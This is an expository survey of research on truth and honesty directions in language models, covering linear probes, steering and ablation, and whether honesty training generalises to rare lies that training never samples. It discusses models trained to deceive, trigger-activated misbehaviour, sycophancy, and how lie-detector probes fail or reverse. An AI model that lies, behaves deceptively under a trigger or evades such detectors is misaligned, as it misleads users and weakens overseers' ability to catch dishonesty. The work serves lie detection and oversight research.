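# Truth and honesty directions in language models, and whether honesty training spreads along them to rare lies

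## Truth directions, honesty directions and the question of transfer

Some of the false statements a language model produces are plain errors, while others contradict information that the model demonstrably has. For one of the tests in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when the prompt was neutral and incorrectly when it implied that the user meant to do harm with the answer.

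Since about 2022, researchers have reported that simple classifiers can detect from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true and, less reliably, whether the model is answering honestly. These findings suggest that if many kinds of lie share an internal feature, training a model not to tell the lies its developers catch might also reduce the lies they never see.

### Activations, probes and directions

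A model processes text in layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to those numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, an activation has 8,192 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions.

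A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. The probes here are linear: they multiply each number in the activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space, and the total measures how far the activation lies along it. The simplest such probe needs hardly any training. Take the activations for some statements known to be true and some known to be false, average each group, and subtract:

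θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The vector θ is a truth direction, meaning that true and false statements separate along it. The score of a new activation x is the product θ · x. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe.

If activations had only two numbers, three true statements might sit at (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), with mean (4, 2), and three false ones at (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is θ = (3, 1). Taking the dot product with θ gives the true statements scores of 10, 15 and 17 and the false ones 1, 5 and 6, so a cut-off at 9, halfway between the two average scores, sorts all six correctly. But a false statement on another topic, at (3, 2), would score 11. It would be misclassified as true and score higher than one of the true statements.

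The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest statement. For a truth probe, it is the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one scores higher. With the seventh statement included, the example has twelve such pairs and the probe orders eleven of them correctly, an AUROC of 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value near 0 means the detector has the order backwards.

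Backwards probes have turned up in more than one study. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple affirmative facts were almost perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On the same facts with a "not" added, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly all false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared only in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar pattern and suggest that early layers may represent something like close association between words, which goes with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". Any claim about "the" truth direction of a model is therefore a claim about one layer and one set of statements used to train the probe. Probe generalization means that a probe trained on one set of statements or lies also works on another.

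Reading a direction does not show that the model uses it. For that, researchers intervene. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs: in the example, adding θ to the average false activation (1, 1) gives (4, 2), the average true one. The experimenters behind *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) multiply the vector by a coefficient, positive to push the model toward a trait and negative to push it away. Ablation instead removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

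x − (θ · x / θ · θ) θ

Both averages in the example are then (−0.2, 0.6). Nora Belrose and colleagues proved that when the two averages are equal, no linear classifier can do better on those data than one that ignores the activation. Marks and Tegmark restate this theorem.

Researchers find an honesty direction by comparing a model's activations when it answers honestly with its activations when it answers deceptively, whereas a truth direction comes from comparing true statements with false ones. They often place the same statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful, a method from representation engineering. The method extends to character traits such as dishonesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference between two average activations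 for such a trait.

### False, believed false, instructed, intended

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. This answer is false whether or not the model represents it as false, was told to answer wrongly, or is trying to make the user believe it. These four properties are distinct, but experiments on lying often conflate them, and a probe that detects one may provide little information about the others.

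Marks and Tegmark study only whether plain factual statements are true or false. They exclude dishonest opinions ("I like that plan") and incorrect answers given because the user asked for them. Wang and colleagues define a lie as any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its intent, so a wrong answer given on request counts as a lie and a genuine error does not. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve the term deception for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and they doubt that many of the examples in the literature qualify. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, for example, is probably responding by reflex rather than trying to influence what Alice believes.

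It is also hard to establish what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may have learned the sentence as a reflex, and is not lying in either case. The paper examines seven families of models trained to deceive and finds limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. It also counts a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes it, whereas Wang and colleagues say that a model that generally knows better but is momentarily confused still lies. The stricter requirement suits probes, because a probe can only read what the activations carry at the time. From here on, "lie" therefore means a statement that a model makes while representing it as false, whether or not it intends to mislead.

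*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage the confusion can do, using a test that sets truth against obedience. The model gets a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so the false answer is the one that follows the instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, every probe from earlier work except one had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, meaning that they mostly ranked obedient falsehoods as truer than disobedient truths. (The exception was a probe whose scores tended to come out reversed on other tests.) Truth and compliance had occurred together in the data used to produce these probes, and the probes were tracking compliance at least in part.

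Role-play makes it even harder to define a lie. When a model playing a conspiracy theorist denies the Moon landing, it is unclear whether the model's belief or the character's should count. Von Klinski and colleagues stipulate that lies are measured against what the model consistently states as its default assistant self, with no incentive to lie. That is sensible for safety, since the user hears the same falsehood either way, though Smith and colleagues would still ask whether the model is deceiving anyone.

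### Lies that training never samples

Developers can train against dishonesty by reinforcement learning. The model runs through an episode, that is, one complete attempt at a task; a person or another model scores the output; and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. In the simplest version each sampled output s contributes

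(r(s) − b) ∇ log p(s)

to the update, where r(s) is its score, b a baseline such as the average score, and ∇ log p(s) the change in parameters that would most quickly make s more probable. A lie with a score below the baseline gets pushed down. A lie that never turns up contributes no term at all.

How easily can a lie stay out of the sample? Let it have a chance of one in a million per episode, independently each time. The chance that 100,000 episodes miss it entirely is

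(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. Even a million episodes miss it 37% of the time, and it takes roughly three million to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make the general point that n samples almost always show nothing when the probability is well below 1/n, and so cannot distinguish one in ten billion from something ten billion times rarer. Deployment is larger than training. Over a billion conversations the one-in-a-million lie would occur about a thousand times. Call it an unsampled lie: a form of lie so rare that it never occurs among the outputs that training scores.

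*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways training can still affect such a lie indirectly. First, the probabilities of all answers to a prompt sum to one, so making honest answers more likely takes probability from the rest. This effect is weak and can reverse. If training eliminates a common lie that made up 10% of answers, and the remaining answers absorb its share in proportion, the one-in-a-million lie becomes slightly more likely, at 1.1 in a million. The second way is generalisation, in which lowering the probability of one output also lowers that of similar ones because the same parameters produce both (how much depends on the overlap between their gradients). When the change in behaviour extends to inputs that training never included, it is training transfer. This differs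 from probe generalisation, because a probe may detect a new kind of lie well even if training on the old kinds leaves the new one as frequent as before.

A lie rate of one in a million could mean either that the model nearly always lies in a rare situation, or that it almost never lies in an everyday one.

Wu and Hilton's experiments clearly illustrate the rare situation. They used small models that always choose the most likely next token, so a given input always produces the same output and the rarity comes entirely from the inputs. Smith and colleagues discuss a more worrying example, models that earlier researchers had trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger phrase appears. How rare such inputs are depends on who is using the model. A change in use, or an adversary looking for the trigger, can make a one-in-a-million input common, and the full misbehaviour then becomes common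 too. The bookkeeping effect does not help here because it works only among answers to the same prompt.

Zhao and colleagues reproduced the everyday situation on a small scale. They trained a small model on a single prompt, "This man is a", allowed it two tokens, and computed the exact probability of offensive completions. Standard reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly but then made little further progress, because the bad completions had become too rare to sample. A variant that sought out low-scoring outputs and penalised them reduced the probability much further, with nearly the same average score. However, this variant needs a scorer that can detect the bad output, which is easy for swear words but may be difficult for a good lie.

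### What the hope requires

Four conditions must hold for honesty training to reach unsampled lies through a shared direction, and each is useful only if the ones before it hold.

1. Different lies share a direction. A lie about a refund and a lie about a hidden goal must separate from honest answers along the same line in activation space. Probe generalization is the usual evidence for this.
2. The model uses that direction when it chooses what to say. Activations may carry information that a probe can read and that has no effect on the output, which is why steering and ablation matter.
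3. Training acts on the direction. It could find some cheaper fix, such as a habit of giving one particular answer to questions about refunds. That would remove the sampled lies and leave the shared mechanism alone.
4. The effect is large enough. Suppose that training divides the odds of lying by 1,000 everywhere. A lie with a one-in-a-million chance in an everyday situation drops to one in a billion. A model that lies 99% of the time in some rare situation still lies 9% of the time there.

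The two kinds of rarity need separate answers because, in the last item, the same shift nearly eliminates one lie but leaves the other a serious problem for anyone who encounters the situation.

Researchers hold four main views on how lies are represented and how training spreads. The shared-direction view is that a model has one general truth direction, along which most lies separate from honest statements whatever their subject or motive. The separate-representations view is that models encode several distinct notions of truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) summarises findings of this kind, in which probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on different kinds of task. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues take the spectrum view in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which holds that one model contains directions of every degree of generality, from one that covers all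 domains to others that cover a single domain. The learned-character view is that honesty training changes the character the model plays, and that the change appears wherever the model plays that character, even if its lies share no truth direction.

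## How a training step against one lie changes another

A model uses the same parameters to produce every answer, so a training step that makes one lie less likely also changes the probabilities of other lies. If the step is small, calculus gives the size of that side effect.

### The first-order rule

Let p be the probability of a common lie on some prompt, and let f = log(p / (1 − p)) be its log-odds. At p = 50% the log-odds are 0, and at 1% they are about −4.6. Let f′ be the log-odds of a rare lie on another prompt. Both depend on the model's parameters w. The gradient ∇f lists how fast f changes with each parameter, so the most direct step against the common lie moves the parameters from w to w − η∇f, where η is a small step size. To first order, the two lies then change by

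Δf ≈ −η ∇f · ∇f

Δf′ ≈ −η ∇f · ∇f′

The effect on the rare lie is therefore (∇f · ∇f′) / (∇f · ∇f) times the effect on the lie being trained against. Training doesn't need to sample the rare lie for this to happen, as long as the two gradients overlap.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) treats this inner product as a kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are for training purposes. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses the same step-by-step reasoning to track how learning one response changes the probability a language model gives to others. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives a simple example using a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one large training step on a 4, the network is more likely to answer "4" when shown a 9, but its output for a 0, which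 looks nothing like a 4, hardly changes.

### Two overlaps, multiplied

Inside one layer the inner product splits in two. Suppose a weight matrix W turns an activation h into an output z = Wh, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to z. This g is the backward signal: it records how the log-odds of the lie would respond if the layer's output moved. The entry of W in row i and column j multiplies h_j and adds the result to z_i, so the gradient for that entry is g_i h_j. Multiplying matching entries for the two lies and adding them up gives

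∇f · ∇f′ = (h · h′)(g · g′)

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) analyzes language-model gradients using the same fact, that for one token the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of its forward input and its backward signal. With several tokens, the gradient is the sum of these products. The overlap between two gradients for a whole model is therefore a sum over all weight matrices and all pairs of tokens, and one layer supplies only some of the terms.

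Suppose activations have three coordinates: a truth component that all lies share, a common topic and a rare context. A common lie has activation h = (1, 2, 0) and a rare one has h′ = (1, 0, 3), so h · h′ is 1 and h · h is 5. If their backward signals g and g′ are identical, a training step against the common lie affects the rare one 20% as much. If g · g′ is half of g · g, the figure is 10%. If the signals are orthogonal, the step doesn't affect the rare lie. If they are opposite, the 20% effect reverses, and training against the common lie makes the rare one more frequent.

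A shared truth direction helps only with the first factor: it makes the activations of different lies overlap, but doesn't determine whether their backward signals agree. It is easy to construct two lies with opposite signals. Suppose the common lie is a "Yes" to "Has my refund gone through?" and the rare lie is a "No" to "Do you have a hidden goal?". Training against the first raises "No" relative to "Yes". At the model's last layer, which outputs a score for each possible next token, the two backward signals point in exactly opposite directions, so with any positive overlap between the activations, that layer's update makes the second lie more likely. The honesty training helps only if changes in earlier layers outweigh this effect, which can happen only if the model uses some common feature to produce both lies.

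A probe that works on both lies is therefore evidence about h · h′. Steering is evidence about g · g′, because adding a small vector u to the layer's output changes f by about g · u. If the same u lowers f for both lies, the two backward signals share at least a component.

### From overlaps to probabilities

Suppose training reduces the rate of the common lie from 50% to 1% while the overlap stays fixed. The common lie's log-odds fall by 4.6. With a 20% share, the rare lie's log-odds fall by 0.92, which multiplies its odds by e^(−0.92), or about 0.4. The table applies this calculation to both kinds of rare lie: a lie the model tells half the time in a rare situation, and a one-in-a-million lie in an everyday one.

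| Backward signals | Share of effect | Rare-situation lie, from 50% | Everyday lie, from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 20% | 28.5% | 0.4 in a million |
| Half matching | 10% | 39% | 0.6 in a million |
| Orthogonal | 0 | 50% | 1 in a million |
| Opposite | −20% | 71.5% | 2.5 in a million |

These gains are modest for a training run that nearly eliminated the lie it targeted. Even with identical backward signals, a model that lies 99% of the time in the rare situation would still lie 97.5% of the time after training. At a 20% share, dividing the odds of the rare lie by 1,000 would require dividing the odds of the common lie by 1,000^5, or 10^15.

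### The push fades as common lies disappear

Sampled training cannot get anywhere near that figure, because it weakens as it succeeds. Recall that each sampled output contributes (r − b)∇log p to a simple reinforcement-learning update. Give an honest answer a score r of 1 and a lie a score of 0. The gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p)∇f for the lie and −p∇f for the honest answer, so the average contribution is

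p(0 − b)(1 − p)∇f + (1 − p)(1 − b)(−p)∇f = −p(1 − p)∇f

The baseline b cancels, and the push on the log-odds scales with p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model lies. This product is 0.25 when the model lies half the time, about 0.01 when it lies 1% of the time and about 0.001 when it lies 0.1% of the time. The rare lie gets a share of this push, which is about 25 times weaker at 1% than at 50%, and about 250 times weaker at 0.1%.

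Each further reduction in the common lie takes much more training. If one month of training brings it from 50% to 1%, reaching 0.1% takes about nine months in total and reaching 0.01% takes almost eight years. At those three points, the rate of the rare-situation lie is 28.5%, 20% and 14%. In algorithms that divide the scores by their standard deviation, the push shrinks more slowly, as the square root of p(1 − p), but a batch with no lies still gives no push.

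Supervised training on honest answers has the same problem. Ren shows that an example's effect on training scales with the gap between the model's prediction and the target. For a two-way choice between an honest answer and a lie, this gap is p, the probability the model gives to the lie. Examples the model has already learned therefore have little effect on its answers to similar ones.

Developers could keep training against a rare lie by writing examples of it themselves instead of waiting for the model to produce them. They could use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a dispreferred response. But Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect" in which running DPO for too long on responses the model didn't generate makes even the desired outputs less likely. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), this happens when the dispreferred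 response is an "easy negative", one that the model already separates well from the preferred response. A lie the model has almost stopped telling fits that description. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven reports of DPO driving the probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses towards zero. The lost probability goes to other responses, and DPO doesn't guarantee that those are honest.

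### Matched pairs

Pairs have a real advantage, though, which is that they can cancel the topic. Suppose training raises some score on an honest answer with activation a⁺ and lowers it on a dishonest answer to the same question with activation a⁻. If both answers send back the same signal g, the change in the weight matrix is

ΔW = η(g a⁺ᵀ − g a⁻ᵀ) = η g (a⁺ − a⁻)ᵀ

where the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Averaged over many pairs, the difference becomes θ = μ(honest) − μ(dishonest). This is the difference-of-means direction, the same vector that a mass-mean probe uses. On any new activation x, the layer's output then shifts by

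ΔW x = η (θ · x) g

The factor θ · x is the probe's score for how honest or dishonest the activation x looks. In this idealised case, training has built the probe into the layer, which now adds the vector g in proportion to that score.

In the worked example, let the honest counterpart of the common lie be (−1, 2, 0). Subtracting the common lie from it gives θ = (−2, 0, 0), which has no topic component. The common lie at (1, 2, 0) and the rare one at (1, 0, 3) both score −2, so the rare lie's activation now gets the full shift instead of a fifth of it.

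The catch is the assumption that both answers send back the same signal. Honest and dishonest answers contain different words, so usually they do not. With different signals g⁺ and g⁻ the update has two parts:

g⁺a⁺ᵀ − g⁻a⁻ᵀ = ½(g⁺ + g⁻)(a⁺ − a⁻)ᵀ + ½(g⁺ − g⁻)(a⁺ + a⁻)ᵀ

The first part of the update runs along the honesty direction. The second runs along the average of the two activations, which in the example is (0, 2, 0) and represents only the topic. This second part teaches the model to answer differently about refunds but doesn't affect the rare lie. Whether training changes the shared mechanism or only the answers about refunds depends on how the update divides between the two parts. Experimenters can test this by ablating the honesty direction during training.

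### Fine-tuning that adds one vector everywhere

If θ · x is roughly the same for every input, the layer adds nearly the same vector each time. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, the constant it adds to its output. Fine-tuning sometimes produces a nearly constant shift like this. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks in which a narrow lesson generalises surprisingly far. In one, the model learns to pick the risky option in a series of choices, though no option is labelled as risky, and afterwards describes itself as a risk-taker.

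They used LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights, on a single layer. They then compared the vectors that the correction added at 20 tokens of a training prompt with those it added at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along one line. Steering vectors extracted from the correction reproduced some of the generalisation on their own, though less reliably.

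This is encouraging for honesty training as far as the first overlap goes, since a vector added even to text about Trafalgar will presumably also be added in the rare situation. It is only weak evidence about the second overlap. The same vector can also have very different effects in different contexts. In another task, the model was supposed to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Adding a single vector to the last token of every prompt made it do this with almost perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same kind. So training that pushes a model toward honesty in every context may not make it honest in all of them, especially if the model has a trigger.

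Training doesn't have to settle on the difference of means either. In two of the tasks, where the model had to work out which city or function a codename stood for, Wang, Engels and colleagues compared their trained steering vectors with the difference between activations for the real name and for the codename. The similarity was very low. When they trained vectors for the same function in five separate runs, those vectors also had little in common with each other. The matched-pair derivation describes the direction of the first training steps, but many other directions may work just as well.

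### Estimating the effect on a direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, turn the gradient rule into a tool for finding the training examples that move a chosen direction v. Ordinary influence functions estimate how a training example changes the loss on a test example. Concept Influence replaces that loss with the size of the test activation along v. Leaving aside a correction for curvature, the score is

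v · M ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation at the same layer, and M measures how strongly a change learned on the training input carries over to the test input. For a single weight matrix feeding that layer, M is just the number h · h′ times the identity matrix, which is the activation overlap again.

Computing M takes a lot of compute, so the lighter versions drop it. Replacing the loss gradient with a difference of activations then gives v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)), which again compares a matched pair. The version that needs the least compute keeps only a(training answer). It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with nearly 20 minutes for the full method.

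Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on four fine-tuning datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained odd opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken maths solutions. They ranked the examples by their estimated effect on an "evil" persona vector, removed the top ones, retrained the model and had another model grade it. The full method beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The versions that needed less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the maths mistakes, the version that needed the least compute sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. The tests covered evil and sycophancy, so the result carries over to lying only by analogy. The failure may still matter for rare lies, because dropping M assumes that the overlap is the same for every pair of inputs,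 and an unsampled lie in a rare situation may have little overlap with the training data.

### A direction that appears too late

A truth direction cannot have caused a lie if it is readable only after the lie is complete. A language model chooses each token from activations at the tokens before it. When it writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." it chooses "Sydney" from the activations up to "is". A probe at the full stop reads an activation that the model computed after it had chosen "Sydney". The model may have evaluated the sentence there, just as it would evaluate a sentence that someone else wrote.

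Penalising a token sends gradients only to activations at earlier positions, so training against "Sydney" sends none to the full stop after it. A direction that appears only after the lie can still affect what the model writes next, such as whether it corrects itself or adds a second lie to support the first. The model also uses the same weights at every position, so an update from a token early in the sentence can change what a probe reads at the end. But evidence that honesty training could work through a direction should come from a probe that reads the activations before the lie begins.

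### Where the approximation breaks

The probability table assumes that each step's effect is linear and that the overlap stays the same over the whole run. Malladi and colleagues tested both assumptions on RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019 that fills in missing words, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Both held consistently on 8 of 14 classification tasks, though the test for linearity was lenient: the linear model only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The approximation worked best when the prompt made the task look like ordinary word prediction, so the model had little to change.

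*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. The bound grows with training time, and a penalty for moving away from the original weights keeps it tighter. A similar error arises when weight updates are translated into steering vectors. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) bounds this error by the model's second derivatives times the square of the update's strength. Using a single vector for all prompts adds a further error because the ideal vector varies from prompt to prompt.

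Reducing a lie from 50% to 1% takes many training steps, and the overlap can change along the way. In Ren's digit experiment, the overlaps changed considerably in size during training, but their ranking stayed fairly stable. If that holds for language models, the formula is better at predicting which lies will decrease most than at predicting by how much.

Developers rarely use plain gradient steps. They usually use Adam, which rescales each parameter's update by its recent gradients. Early in training, this comes close to keeping only the sign of each gradient entry, and Malladi and colleagues derive a different kernel for that case. In the worked example, keeping only the signs turns h = (1, 2, 0) into (1, 1, 0). The overlap with the rare lie is still 1, but the common lie's overlap with its own update falls from 5 to 3, so with identical backward signals the rare lie's share rises from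 a fifth to a third. Late in training, there may be no fixed kernel that describes Adam. The 20% is an illustration, and finding the real number requires experiments that train on some lies and measure others.

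## The case for one shared truth direction

The 20% effect in the worked example came from a single truth component shared by two otherwise unrelated lies. On the shared-direction view, real models have such a component. The strongest argument for this view is that tracking whether a text is true helps a model predict it, that one representation of truth works for every topic, and that this representation is cleaner in larger models. When a probe trained on one kind of statement fails on another, defenders of the view argue that the probe learned a mix of the truth direction and something specific to its training data.

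The claim that a shared truth direction exists is hard to refute, because if a probe works on cities and fails on chemistry, a more general direction might still exist. A probe can also appear to confirm the claim when it is false. Suppose a model represents truth about cities along a direction t₁ and truth about chemistry along a perpendicular direction t₂. The sum t₁ + t₂ then separates true from false statements on both topics, because true and false statements about cities differ only along t₁, and those about chemistry only along t₂. A probe trained on both topics could find this sum and look universal, even though the model has two separate directions. A probe is therefore good evidence for a shared direction only if it also works on kinds of statements it wasn't trained on.

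### Probes with and without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, which they introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), is contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", of which exactly one is true. A linear probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

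(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term penalises uncertainty. The total loss is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and it reaches zero only when one statement gets 1 and the other gets 0. Before training, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" statement's activation and does the same for the "No" statements. Otherwise the probe could reach zero loss just by detecting which word came last.

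However, any property of the question can produce the same structure as truth. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a 1 and "No" a 0 when the question mentions a film, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Its loss would be zero even though it didn't track truth. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition, and that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) applies the same point to the subtraction step. Removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" takes away the most prominent feature, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either.

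Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used labels instead. Their 2023 classifier was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained versions of it on five layers of two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, using true and false statements about six topics. They always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. The classifier was accurate on topics it had not seen, which suggested that the models represented truth in a way that did not depend on the topic, although all its training statements were affirmative.

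### Simple facts, larger models

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements whose truth or falsity the models had very likely learned, so they built most of their datasets from templates that place cities in countries, translate Spanish words or compare numbers. They added negated versions and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They studied the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

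"The Geometry of Truth" describes an experiment to find where a model might store the truth of a statement. The model was given two prompts that differed in one word, one ending with the claim that Toronto is in Canada and the other with the claim that Chicago is, and had to continue each with TRUE or FALSE. The experiment then copied activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the verdict moved. Besides those at the city name and the final position, where the verdict forms, the activations that mattered were at the end of the statement and its full stop.

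Probes that read these activations transferred well in the larger models. A probe trained only on number comparisons was more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary in both the 13B and the 70B model. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" seems to have little in common with a mistranslated noun except being false. The geometry also changed with model size. In the 13B model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70B model both sets separated along a common direction.

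True sentences also tend to be likely ones, and a model trained to predict text must represent likelihood. To test whether truth probes were only detecting likelihood, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on text with no factual content that ended in either the most likely word or the hundredth most likely. This probe separated true from false statements well on Spanish vocabulary, where truth and likelihood go together, but did worse than chance on some datasets where they conflict. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Truth probes still worked on such statements, so they must have detected something besides likelihood.

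Marks and Tegmark also used Spanish vocabulary in their interventions. They showed the model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one, and shifted the new statement's activations along a probe's direction. A score of 0 means that the verdict did not change, and 1 means that the model called a false statement TRUE as confidently as it would a real truth, or the reverse. In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction from affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. In the 70B model, it scored 0.81 and 0.95. A direction from logistic regression, which fits the weights to predict the labels as well as possible, scored only 0.33 and 0.52 in the 13B model, although the two probes classified Spanish vocabulary about equally well.

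These scores are high for a direction derived from sentences about cities. But one control, the mass-mean direction from the likely-text dataset, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, even though it was a poor truth probe. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the vocabulary test (r = 0.95), but they leave the question open. Also, the interventions changed the model's verdict on a statement in its prompt, which is a different task from deciding whether to tell the truth.

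### The word "not"

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised the best-known objection in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023). They tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on statements with "not" inserted, and it failed. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlated with truth in its training data but not elsewhere. If a probe fails on negated statements, there is little reason to trust it to detect a lie about a hidden goal.

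Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that the failure was real but that a general direction existed all the same. They model the activation of a statement on topic i as

a ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μᵢ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction that points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

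The formula shows what goes wrong with a probe trained only on affirmative statements. For those, p = 1, so true and false differ along t_G + t_P, and that sum is the direction the probe learns. Negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The overlap between the two is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the general direction (t_G) is longer than the polarity-sensitive one (t_P), a probe trained on affirmative statements still partly works on negated ones. If the two are the same length, the probe performs at chance on negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it ranks false negated statements above true ones. This would explain the reversed probes in early layers. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in the 13B model. Affirmative and negated city statements separated along opposite directions in early layers, then along perpendicular directions, and finally along the same direction.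 Training the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

Bürger and colleagues fitted the two vectors by least squares to activations from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. The general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 when affirmative and negated statements were combined. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. They found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

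The better evidence for a shared direction is that t_G also separated true from false statements of kinds it had not trained on, including German statements and statements joined by "and" or "or". Without this result, t_G could be just the average of an affirmative and a negated truth direction, and any two directions have an average. Adding the new kinds of statement to the data revealed no important third direction. But when Bürger and colleagues removed both vectors from the activations, true and false city statements remained separable along another direction, which did not carry over to other topics. So even in the best case for a shared direction, the model also has narrower ones, and the spectrum view starts from these.

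### Forty-one datasets for training, eight for testing

Template sentences are very different from ordinary questions and answers. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 task types, trained probes on 41 of them, and held out three entire task types for testing: answering short factual questions, summarising articles, and completing sentences.

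They first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, as others had done. TruthfulQA is a popular set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In Llama 2 7B, a logistic-regression probe classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54% of answers in the eight test datasets. A mass-mean probe dropped from 77% to 51%. Guessing gives 50%, so these probes had learned almost nothing about truth in general.

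Training on all 41 datasets raised accuracy on the unseen tasks to about 70% for both probes, compared with 65% from asking the model whether the answer was correct. The variety of datasets mattered far more than the amount of data, since ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800. The mass-mean probe reached 74% in Llama 2 13B and 77% in Mistral 7B.

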